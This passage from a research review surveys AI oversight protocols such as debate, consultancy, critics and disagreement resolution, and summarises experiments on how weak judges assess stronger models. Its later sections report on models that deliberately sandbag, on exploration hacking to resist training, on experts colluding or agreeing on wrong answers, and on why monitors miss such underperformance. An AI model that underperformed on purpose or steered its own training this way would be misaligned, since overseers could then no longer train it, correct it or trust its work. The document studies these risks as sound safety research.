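The comparison changes if the supervisor uses the verdicts to train the expert, rewarding it whenever the judge accepts its answer. In the illustration, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones under open consultancy, so an expert that corrects a mistake before answering raises its chance of a reward by 15 percentage points. Under open debate the rates are 82% and 50%, so the same correction raises it by 32 points. Neither gain depends on how often the expert is right to begin with. If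 the expert is right on 88 questions out of 100, it is rewarded for nine of its 12 wrong answers under consultancy and six under debate. However, it also goes unrewarded for about 16 right answers under debate, compared with about nine under consultancy.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that training with consultancy risks amplifying the expert's existing mistakes, and that open debate is less likely to amplify them. But they trained no models, and these rates would shift during training as the expert learned which answers convince the judge.

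### A critic that may agree

In open debate, the second expert has to attack the first expert's answer even when that answer is right, which may be why judges rejected more right answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this requirement. In their proposer-critic debates, a proposer writes a solution, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees. The critic is told that it loses if it objects to a solution that the judge finds correct. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family decides whether the solution is right. The baseline was open consultancy with the same proposer.

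The tasks had answers that a program could check. One set was 976 programming contest problems, in which the proposer's code had to pass hidden tests. The other was the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a model sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid, with every cell correct. The judge saw the full problem and solution, so the experts' only advantage over the judge was ability.

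Plain accuracy would flatter a judge who accepts everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, she scores 75% without reading any. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores. For right solutions, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of right solutions she accepts, $FP$ the number of wrong ones she accepts, and $FN$ the number of right ones she rejects. For wrong solutions, $TP$ becomes the number of wrong solutions she rejects, and the two kinds of error swap places. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.86 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so her macro-F1 is only 0.43.

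| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (expert, judge) | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
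| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. With the Gemini models, false acceptances fell from 18.3% of all puzzles to 8.3%. The reported error counts also allow an approximate split of judge accuracy for three pairings in which both protocols covered nearly the same solutions.

| Experts and judge | Accuracy on right solutions, consultancy → debate | Accuracy on wrong solutions, consultancy → debate |
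|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 95% → 95% | 39% → 67% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 96% → 99% | 30% → 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 93% → 95% | 58% → 58% |

Unlike in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, hearing a critic did not make judges reject more right solutions, so for the Qwen and Opus pairings debate beats consultancy however often the proposer is right. Critics rejected right solutions in only 3.5% of the larger Qwen model's debates and in fewer than 2% of the puzzle debates. With these figures, if the proposer is right less than about 94% of the time, the Qwen judge in a debate does better than a judge who accepts every solution. Under consultancy, that limit is about 89%. The proposer was actually right 74% of the time.

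When the Opus judge saw only the solutions, it accepted about 65% of the right ones and rejected about 60% of the wrong ones. After it saw the proposer's one-sided defense, it accepted 96% of the right ones but rejected only 30% of the wrong ones. The defense helped it recognize correct rules but also made incorrect rules look plausible.

Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse error in training. Rewarding a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a deserved reward.

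### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked for what separated the three pairings that gained from the two that did not. In all five pairings, models were better at checking solutions than at finding them (they solved 60–74% of the problems but correctly classified 76–91% of the solutions), so this advantage does not explain the difference.

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when shown the solution without arguments. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to learn from the critic's opinion.

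The pairings also differed in whether the judge checked the critic's claims. Claude Opus reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code on an input. In the pairings that gained, judges did so in at least 88% of their correct verdicts under both consultancy and debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate, and the smallest Qwen judge dropped from 67% to 53%. These two judges summarized what each side had said instead of testing the critic's objection.

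One programming problem asked for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the proposed program rejected only totals below $n$. A Qwen judge that saw no criticism reran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge tested the program with $n=3$ and $s=3$, which neither expert had run, and found that it would build a tree with a total of 5.

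In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge responded with a table that wrongly showed the program treating zero as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Two follow-up tests with the larger Qwen experts support the idea that a critic helps only a judge that is weaker at checking than the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with a model as strong as the critic, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored much higher under consultancy and about the same under debate.

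The researchers also simplified the judge's instructions, which had told it to distrust the proposer and verify everything independently. Those instructions sometimes caused errors. In one debate, both experts had rightly approved a program, but the judge rejected it for writing to the wrong end of a list, although the preceding line prevented that. With simpler instructions, the original judge did better under consultancy, and debate's advantage shrank to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more reliable estimate. With both changes at once, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it more often returned verdicts the software could not read.

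Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The pairings that gained also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain part of the pattern, and two of those pairings worked on puzzles, which are much harder than the programming problems. For the two pairings without a gain, the data rule out only improvements larger than about 3 to 5 points. No person checked Claude's reviews of the transcripts.

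Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small set of solutions with known answers before relying on debate. This is easy for code, but much harder for a research proposal or an experimental design, where a supervisor would most need the help. Consultancy and debate also do not always make judges more accurate. In a newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, model judges' accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after a consultancy and from 85% to 79% after a debate.

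### One critique instead of a debate

A debate uses more computation than a consultancy, and that alone might explain the gain. To test this, Elasky and colleagues gave two Qwen judges a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first one's. The stronger judge's macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points, which could be chance, and the weaker judge's fell by 5.6 points.

This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment on trained debaters, in which showing the judge two independent cases gave most of the benefit of debate. But those two consultants always defended opposite answers, so the judge always heard a case against the wrong one. Two consultants who choose their own answers may write programs with the same bug, and neither is assigned to look for it.

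The speeches after the critic's opening statement made very little difference. Elasky and colleagues also showed judges only the solution and that statement. In the three pairings that gained, this produced the same verdict as the full debate on 94–99% of the problems. For the larger Qwen experts, macro-F1 was 0.846 with the single critique and 0.833 with the full debate. Judging a stored solution cost about 2 cents with one critique and 6 cents with a debate. For the Opus models, the costs were \$0.76 and \$1.55, respectively.

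The result is easier to understand for code than for most subjects. A critic can name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can trace the program on that input, which leaves little to argue about. A false objection can mislead the judge in the same way. In one debate, a Qwen critic left out a step when it traced a correct program, and repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. The proposer's rebuttal contained the information the judge needed, but such cases were too rare to affect the averages.

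Elasky and colleagues limit the finding to judging finished answers. Rebuttals could still help in training, for instance by giving the models more varied examples to learn from. Their tasks also gave the experts no reason to build the obfuscated arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, since a critic with one failing input can ignore the proposer's defense, however many steps it has.

### Letting the experts settle it

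A judge who can't tell which of two experts is right might ask them to resolve the matter between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, adapted from human mediation, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. In each turn, both experts read the other's last argument, identify the point on which the disagreement depends, and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. The exchange stops when they agree, or after five turns. In the comparison debates, neither expert could change its answer.

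The experiments used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions, mostly from the sciences and other graduate subjects. For each question, two models had independently given different answers, exactly one of which was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| What the judge gets | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
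| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultancies | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

These judges did about as well with debate as they would have by picking one of the two experts at random. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in 8.

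The judge contributed almost nothing to this success. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore measures how well two models correct each other. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 produced better answers through the exchange than either had given alone. With GPT-4o and Claude, a supervisor would have done better to copy Claude, but only if she already knew that Claude was the better model.

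Experts can also talk each other into a mistake, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three collections, either GPT-4o or Claude started with the right answer every time. Judges were right about 57% of the time when they read the two models' cases separately, but only about 38% of the time after the models had conferred. GPT-4o was especially quick to change its answer. It went from a wrong answer to the right one in 50% of its moves, and from the right answer to a wrong one in 36%.

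The benefit depended on how weak the judge was. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, and ranked the three judges on each collection by their accuracy without help. Compared with debate, disagreement resolution improved the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3 points on average, but the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. A judge that can follow an argument benefits from seeing both sides, and loses that benefit when the experts present a consensus. These averages come from only one pair of experts, so the small losses are weak evidence that disagreement resolution is worse for stronger judges.

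Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts follow their instructions and reason honestly. Debate also fails if both experts want to deceive the judge, but disagreement resolution fails if just one expert is stubborn and the other gives in. A judge who accepts 605 out of 607 agreements would not notice this failure.

### Mistakes that two models share

The disagreement experiment left out every question the two experts agreed on from the start, including those they both got wrong. The proposer-critic debates give some idea of how common such shared mistakes are, because the critic was a copy of the proposer and was free to agree with it.

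From the counts that Elasky and colleagues report, one can work out how often critics approved a wrong solution.

| Model | Share of wrong solutions that the critic approved | Solutions that were right | Right among those the critic approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 63% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 27% | 74% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37% | 65% | 81% |
| Opus 4.6 | 51% | 61% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 68% | 79% |

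When two copies of Opus agree that a puzzle solution is right, it is still wrong about a quarter of the time. In at least 85% of the mistaken approvals that Claude reviewed, the critic had adopted the proposer's rule or its way of breaking up the problem, and had checked the solution against that instead of the problem itself. Judges made the same mistake on the puzzles. The critic's errors limit how much any judge could gain, because judges who benefited from a critic ended up within three macro-F1 points of it.

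A critic from another company might catch more of these errors. Elasky and colleagues didn't try one, and their judges came from the same families as their experts, so all three parties to a debate could miss the same errors. It is also unclear how much a critic from another company would help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that capable models resemble one another, which weakens any scheme in which one model supervises another. In one of its comparisons, Gemma 2 27B judged dozens of models from six families, ranging from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. If models grow more alike as they improve, a supervisor can't treat agreement between two developers' models as two independent opinions.

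### Whether the judge found the real flaw

All these experiments count a verdict as correct if it matches an answer key, but the key may be wrong. Elasky and colleagues had earlier run debates on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks. Judges there accepted 90% of supposedly wrong programs after a debate, against 30% when they saw the program alone. The cause turned out to be flaws in the tasks. A review, done largely by language models, found problems in 646 of the 1,140. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. From January 1 to January 10 that makes ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both experts wrote programs that returned ten and the judge approved them, so all three were marked wrong.

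A judge can also match the answer key for a bad reason. In a trial debate on a mathematics problem, the proposer reached the right number by assuming, without proof, that a particular sequence was the best possible one. The critic approved the assumption, and the debate was scored as a success because the number matched the key. Accepting unproven assumptions in this way would let a false one through on another problem, so Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments.

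*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for testing whether a judge or critic has found the actual error. It contains long solutions that experts either confirmed as correct or marked with the specific mistake. These include 222 usable solutions to medical exam questions, 382 to hard science questions and 190 to mathematical problems. The dataset also includes 1,266 arguments for and against proposed programs. For law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, experts assessed about 4,000 individual sentences.

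A model taking the test must first label a solution correct or incorrect, then describe any flaw it finds. A Claude model then compares that description with the expert's. In one set of programming questions, every argument reaches the right verdict on a program but misidentifies what is wrong with it, so a judge who looks only at the verdict would accept them all.

These annotations could also help explain why debate fails on harder questions. Recchia and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations. The judge may have more trouble following good arguments, or the experts on both sides may increasingly resort to bad ones. Judge accuracy would fall in either case, but training would teach the experts to be dishonest only in the second. To detect that, researchers need to know which of the flaws that experts point out are real. The models that Recchia and colleagues tested varied widely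 in their ability to find errors, so researchers can choose a model that does poorly on a subject as the judge and one that does well as the expert.

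## Experts that deliberately underperform

Few researchers have directly tested what happens when an expert in a debate or consultancy sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. Most work on sandbagging concerns capability tests, in which a developer wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging on these tests from sandbagging on work such as security reviews, which a person or a weaker model usually checks without an answer key. A judge who consults an expert also has to assess the expert's work without an answer key.

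Renan Cunha's *Debate with Sandbagging*, a final project for a training course, extended the design of Khan and colleagues from two debaters to two teams. The debaters were GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, two small OpenAI models, and GPT-4.1 mini was also the judge. The judge became more accurate as the teams grew, but less accurate when Cunha instructed all but one of the debaters on the correct side to sandbag.

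The test was run once, on 15 questions, and was not peer reviewed. Each question is worth almost seven percentage points, so a small drop could easily be chance. The design also doesn't isolate the cause of a drop. If four teammates share their side's speeches equally, the one honest debater gives only a quarter of them against a full opposing team, so the judge may have read less in favor of the truth.

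Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* reports a preliminary single-round test in which a deliberately weak case for the better of two programs often led model judges to pick the worse one. The effect was strongest on weaker judges.

### What holding back should do to the judge

With so little direct evidence, the effect on the judge has to be estimated from other results. The figures below are inferences, not measurements.

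The Elo formula that Khan and colleagues used can estimate the effect of sandbagging in debate. Suppose the correct side has a 100-point advantage when both debaters do their best, and a debater that sandbags plays 200 points below its strength.

| Correct side | Wrong side | Correct side's advantage | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its best | Does its best | 100 points | 64% |
| Holds back | Does its best | −100 points | 36% |
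| Does its best | Holds back | 300 points | 85% |
| Holds back | Holds back | 100 points | 64% |

When only the correct side holds back, the judge does worse than she would by guessing. This harm depends on the debater holding back only when it is on the correct side. If one debater held back in every debate, it would be on the correct side half the time, and the judge's accuracy would average about 60%, only slightly below the original 64%.

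The size of the drop also depends on the correct answer's initial advantage. In the main comparison by Khan and colleagues, a 200-point handicap would lower the model judges' accuracy from 76% to 50% and the human judges' from 88% to about 70%. Nobody knows whether 200 points is a realistic handicap. Honest debaters in the hidden-story experiments often accidentally left out decisive evidence, and a deliberate omission would look the same to the judge.

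The last row of the table is probably too optimistic. The formula uses only the difference between the two sides, so it predicts no change when two copies of a model underperform equally. But the side arguing for the truth gets its advantage largely from evidence, such as a line in the story that settles the question. If neither debater quotes that line, the advantage shrinks and the judge's accuracy moves toward 50%.

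A consultant can mislead the judge by arguing weakly for the truth. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges accepted the right answer in about 88% of sessions with an honest human consultant and the wrong answer in 40% of sessions with a dishonest one. Suppose the consultant's true cases became just as unconvincing as its false ones. The judge would then accept each 40% of the time, and her accuracy would be

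$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5.$$

Judge accuracy could fall further, because judges learn to treat evasive answers as a sign that the consultant is defending a falsehood. With two options, a judge who distrusts a weak case for the right answer chooses the wrong one. Asking more questions helps only if the consultant answers them properly.

A critic in a proposer-critic debate can underperform by agreeing with a wrong solution. When Elasky and colleagues paired two Qwen models, the judge rejected 67% of wrong solutions after a debate and 39% after a consultancy. A critic that approved everything would give the judge no more information than a consultancy does. With the proposer right 74% of the time, as in that experiment, judge accuracy would fall from about 88% to 80%. It might fall further, because the judge would hear two models endorse the solution instead of one.

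A judge would struggle to notice an expert deliberately underperforming. Critics often approve wrong solutions by mistake, so a strong critic that sandbags would look like a weaker one. Elasky and colleagues found no gain from debate with weaker critics. If the proposer and critic are copies of the same model with the same reason to hold back, the judge gets a flawed answer and an approval of it. Jiang and colleagues found that weak judges rarely question experts who agree.

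### Why the reward is meant to prevent it

Debate discourages deliberate underperformance in a way that consultancy does not, because the game is zero-sum and a debater that holds back in training gives reward to its opponent. In the table, the correct side wins 64% of the time if both debaters hold back. Either debater could then gain by doing its best while the other held back: the correct side could raise its win rate to 85%, and the wrong side could raise its win rate from 36% to 64%. An agreement to hold back is therefore unstable, provided that the judge responds to better arguments.

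The debaters must also try the better arguments during training, because reinforcement learning can't reinforce an argument that the model never makes. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if a model exploits this. The paper defines exploration hacking as a model strategically altering what it tries during training to influence the result.

One common training method has the model attempt each task several times and scores every attempt relative to the group's average. In the invented debate about the freighter, suppose the model makes eight attempts at arguing that the engineer does not want to be rescued. In one attempt it quotes the scene with the hidden coil and wins, and it loses the other seven. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the average is 0.125. The winning attempt is 0.875 above that, so training makes the model more likely to use that quotation.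 If the model leaves the scene out of all eight attempts and loses each time, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the reward.

A weak model that had overlooked the scene would produce the same eight losses. Jang and colleagues therefore count a model as exploration hacking only if, on a meaningful share of the training tasks, it almost never produces the behavior the developer wants but is capable of producing it. They suggest treating it as evidence of capability if the model behaves as wanted after a slight rewording of the prompt or a small change to its internal parameters. They describe these criteria as heuristics and invite improvements.

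To test whether a model could do this, Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the lost performance. Some models kept their low scores on those tasks while performing normally on related ones. Monitoring could detect these models, and training them on examples of good work quickly restored their abilities. Leading models that had not been trained to underperform sometimes reasoned explicitly about limiting what they tried, if they had enough information about their training. Jang and colleagues conclude that these models could already reason their way to a plan, and that mainly a lack of inclination kept them from acting on it.

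### What a safety case for debate would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how much depends on this problem. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a model that does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four steps:

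1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play, where neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. When debaters play that well, the model's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training while the model is in use keeps the share of errors small.
4. The setting is safe enough that this many errors cannot cause a disaster.

Exploration hacking would undermine step 1. Developers normally take a flattening reward curve as a sign that training has finished, but the curve also flattens when debaters have made the most of the arguments they were willing to try and left better ones untried. The theorems about optimal debate would not apply to these debaters. Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main threat to this step, though they call that view "mostly a hunch".

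Their sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models are not passing up substantial reward. With this guarantee, nobody has to find out why a model holds back, or even define deception. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain one, but they offer some ideas. One is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't neglecting much stronger arguments. Another is to draw many answers from a trusted model and keep the best one, which gives a lower limit on what further exploration should achieve.

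The test with a frozen Alice can miss her weaknesses if Bob is a copy of her, because her reward would also hold up if he declined to look for them. Buhl and colleagues expect reliable guarantees to require new methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its behavior.

The sketch makes other demanding assumptions. The debate protocol has to prevent obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, which requires arguments to be stable, to do this. The human judgments used in training must reward correct answers reliably enough, without a systematic bias that debaters could exploit. More thorough exploration doesn't help against sandbagging if the judge rewards the wrong arguments. Finally, a few bad decisions must be able to do only limited damage before the next round of training, because a bound on the share of errors does little to ensure safety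 when a single error could be catastrophic.

Buhl and colleagues add a further check for finished research. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate reduces the effect of accidental errors, but it would do little against a checker that held back in the same way every time, so the checker also needs an exploration guarantee.

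### Training sandbagging out of a debater

In a LessWrong post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested how well debate training removes existing sandbagging. They measured whether the debaters' performance recovered but did not measure the judge's accuracy.

In one experiment, a proposer lied on half of a set of exam questions and told the truth on the rest. A small Llama model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with each answer. The researchers had trained the critic to defer to the proposer on health questions, and they used only questions it could answer correctly alone. The trained critic caught 8% of the lies about health, compared with 56% for the original model.

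They then rewarded the critic for correct verdicts, but varied how often the judge noticed the critic deferring to a lie about health. A judge of strength $c$ penalized this deference with probability $c$. A critic that kept deferring earned $1-c$ on average, while a critic that caught the lies earned 1, so the incentive to improve was $c$. With a perfect judge, the critic's detection rate had reached about 74% after 6,380 training steps and was still rising. An otherwise identical critic that had never learned to defer had leveled off near 90% long before. The gap between the two critics grew steadily as the judge got weaker. Two language models serving as judges did slightly worse than artificial judges that caught deference at the same rate.

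This result is awkward for scalable oversight, which assumes a weak judge. But Brown and colleagues note that weaker judges in their design also gave noisier rewards, so the experiment can't show whether the judge's weakness or the noise slowed the recovery.

In another experiment, the researchers first trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to give wrong answers on every subject. They then trained two copies of it to debate each other, rewarding the winner, and instructed both to keep deliberately underperforming on health questions but answer normally on other subjects. Accuracy recovered well on the other subjects but much more slowly on health, and longer debates slowed it further.

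The transcripts ruled out the possibility that the debaters were using additional rounds to collude on a wrong answer. The debaters agreed less often on health questions than on others, and the judges usually penalized attempts to sandbag. The cause was how training carried over from one subject to another. Health questions made up only about 14% of the training. Without the instruction to sandbag, training on other subjects alone improved health answers almost as much as training on health did, but with the instruction, almost none of that improvement carried over. When the researchers made health questions half of the training, the groups with and without the instruction recovered at the same rate.

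A zero-sum reward can therefore work as intended on every training question and still leave sandbagging in place on a subject that rarely comes up in training. The remedy is to train more on that subject, but Brown and colleagues point out that a developer usually wouldn't know which subject it is. They used small models that answered multiple-choice questions, and they didn't test any realistic countermeasures.

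### Telling sandbagging from weakness

Clinical psychologists have long faced a similar problem with patients who may be faking an impairment. One of their methods is a memory test with two options per question. A patient who can't remember anything will guess and get about half the answers right. On 100 questions, a guesser scores 35 or less only about 0.2% of the time, so a patient who scores that low almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. The test rarely gives a false alarm, but it misses most people who are faking, because few of them score that low.

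Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested three small language models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so guessing would give 10%. When the prompt told the models to underperform deliberately, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction. Llama 3 8B followed it, and its accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points depending on the subject. But it did this mainly by favoring certain answer positions, choosing option E for 32% of the questions and F for 26%. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 points.

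Small models can avoid right answers when given a different instruction. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3%. Apparently these models did not treat "deliberately underperform" as an instruction to find the right answer and then avoid it.

Llama might have favored E and F because of how the question writers had arranged the wrong answers. To check, Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) rotated the options on the same 2,000 questions. Llama chose E for 51% of them in the original order and 50% after the rotation. With the rotated options, it was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was E and 4% of the time when it was A. When it answered honestly in the original order, it was right 38% of the time overall.

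Cacioli's main preregistered test was nevertheless inconclusive. It measured whether Llama kept the same letter on more than half of the questions, and Llama did so on only 37%. Llama's overall preference for certain positions was stable, but the questions on which it chose them varied. The evidence also comes from a single model, since Qwen and Phi again barely complied. A lopsided choice of letters may be a useful warning sign in small models, but nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would produce the same pattern, and more capable models may not take this shortcut.

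*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a more general precaution from clinical testing, checking that a model's answers depend on the content of the questions before interpreting its score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares the questions a model gets right with those a model of its overall ability should get right. This flags most models that underperform selectively but largely misses those that underperform uniformly. To detect a uniform drop, a supervisor needs to compare the model's result with an earlier, honest one from the same model.

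The below-chance test could also apply to debate. In the earlier calculation, the judge's accuracy fell to 36% when the debater arguing for the correct answer held back by 200 points. On 100 questions with known answers, a judge who was guessing would do that badly about 0.3% of the time. But a judge could also get that score with honest debaters if the questions were misleading, as when evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues fell below chance without any sandbagging. And if the debater held back by only 100 points, the judge would score 50%, as a supervisor would expect with two weak debaters.

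In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers could not reliably tell sandbagging models from ordinary ones, although training on one correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' performance. In *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to hide a goal underperformed on 43% of questions when a note warned that high scores would count against it, and on none without the warning. After training had made the warning more believable, the model underperformed on 96%.

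Training on correct demonstrations is therefore more promising than trying to detect when a model is deliberately underperforming. It suits capability tests, where the testers already have the answers. A judge usually consults an expert because she can't produce a correct answer herself, so she would have to use demonstrations from easier questions and hope that the improvement carries over to hard ones. The results of Brown and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it would.

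## How the judge's beliefs and habits affect accuracy

Judges in the hidden-story experiments began with almost no opinion about the answers. Most supervisors won't be so neutral. They may already have views on the subject, or know the model is usually right and be inclined to agree with it. They also have habits that affect their verdicts, such as preferring longer arguments or, as in some of the human debates, stopping too early. So two supervisors could hear the same experts and reach different verdicts.

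### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers screened 650 people and picked 68 judges. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were skeptical of it. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They answered true or false and stated their confidence, then spent three rounds with GPT-4o in either a consultancy or a debate, and answered again. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

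| Judges | Accuracy before → after consultancy | Accuracy before → after debate | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10.1 points |

Debate's overall lead was about ten points, as in the two hidden-story experiments with human judges. Among skeptics, the lead could be due to chance. The paper's main text gives p = 0.2 for this lead, but a caption gives p < 0.01. With about 220 sessions per protocol, p = 0.2 is more plausible.

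Both groups gained about seven points from debate, so these figures don't show that debate works best for people whose beliefs are already sound. The groups differed in how they responded to a single consultant. The session counts imply that mainstream judges were right 86% of the time when the consultant was right and 29% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 47% for skeptics. The skeptics' distrust helped them because about half of the consultants were defending a falsehood. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time, the same rates would have put the mainstream judges slightly ahead, at 80% against 78%.

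When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, about half of the judges gave up their answer, and among mainstream judges 60% did. This contradicts the paper's suggestion that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them. Accuracy fell in sessions with a disagreeing consultant because such a consultant was usually wrong. Judges began with the right answer more than 60% of the time, and a coin flip decided which answer the consultant argued for.

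The human results cover a single subject, since the researchers tested climate claims only with model judges.

### Recording beliefs before the debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers topics on which people have weaker opinions, such as quantum computers, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft. Each judge first chose between a true and a false general statement, for instance about whether people have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers split the judges into two groups by this choice and randomly dropped some responses to keep the groups roughly balanced.

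The judge then chose between two specific claims, each matching one of the general statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other was that it paid for research into such flights and concluded they were not viable. Next she read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy, and chose again. Each judge took part in only one session.

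The debate group's rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (92 judges, p = 0.028), but the consultancy group's fall from 51.3% to 48.8% is not (80 judges, p = 1.0). Both p-values are adjusted for multiple tests. After a debate, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched from right to wrong. After a consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

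Among the 45 debate judges who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% before the debate to 44.4% after it. Among the 47 who began with the true one, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own.

On final answers alone, debate was ahead by nine points. A rough calculation suggests that, with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The change in accuracy from first to last answer was 19 points more favorable under debate, a difference chance would produce about one time in thirty. But this comparison can also mislead, because the debate group began with more wrong answers to correct. It is fairer to calculate separately how often right judges became wrong and how often wrong judges became right, which the reported figures for both studies allow.

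| Judges | Right → wrong, consultancy | Right → wrong, debate | Wrong → right, consultancy | Wrong → right, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 36% | 13% | 42% | 43% |
| COVID-19, skeptical | 25% | 17% | 49% | 46% |
| Scientific topics | 44% | 11% | 41% | 35% |

Judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it about equally often under both protocols. Debate's advantage came almost entirely from judges who began with the right answer and kept it, although for the skeptics the difference is small enough to be chance. A likely reason is that when a consultant is dishonest, a judge who has the right answer hears nobody defend it, whereas in a debate somebody always does. But in a debate somebody also defends the wrong answer, which may be why judges correct no more of their mistakes under debate than under consultancy.

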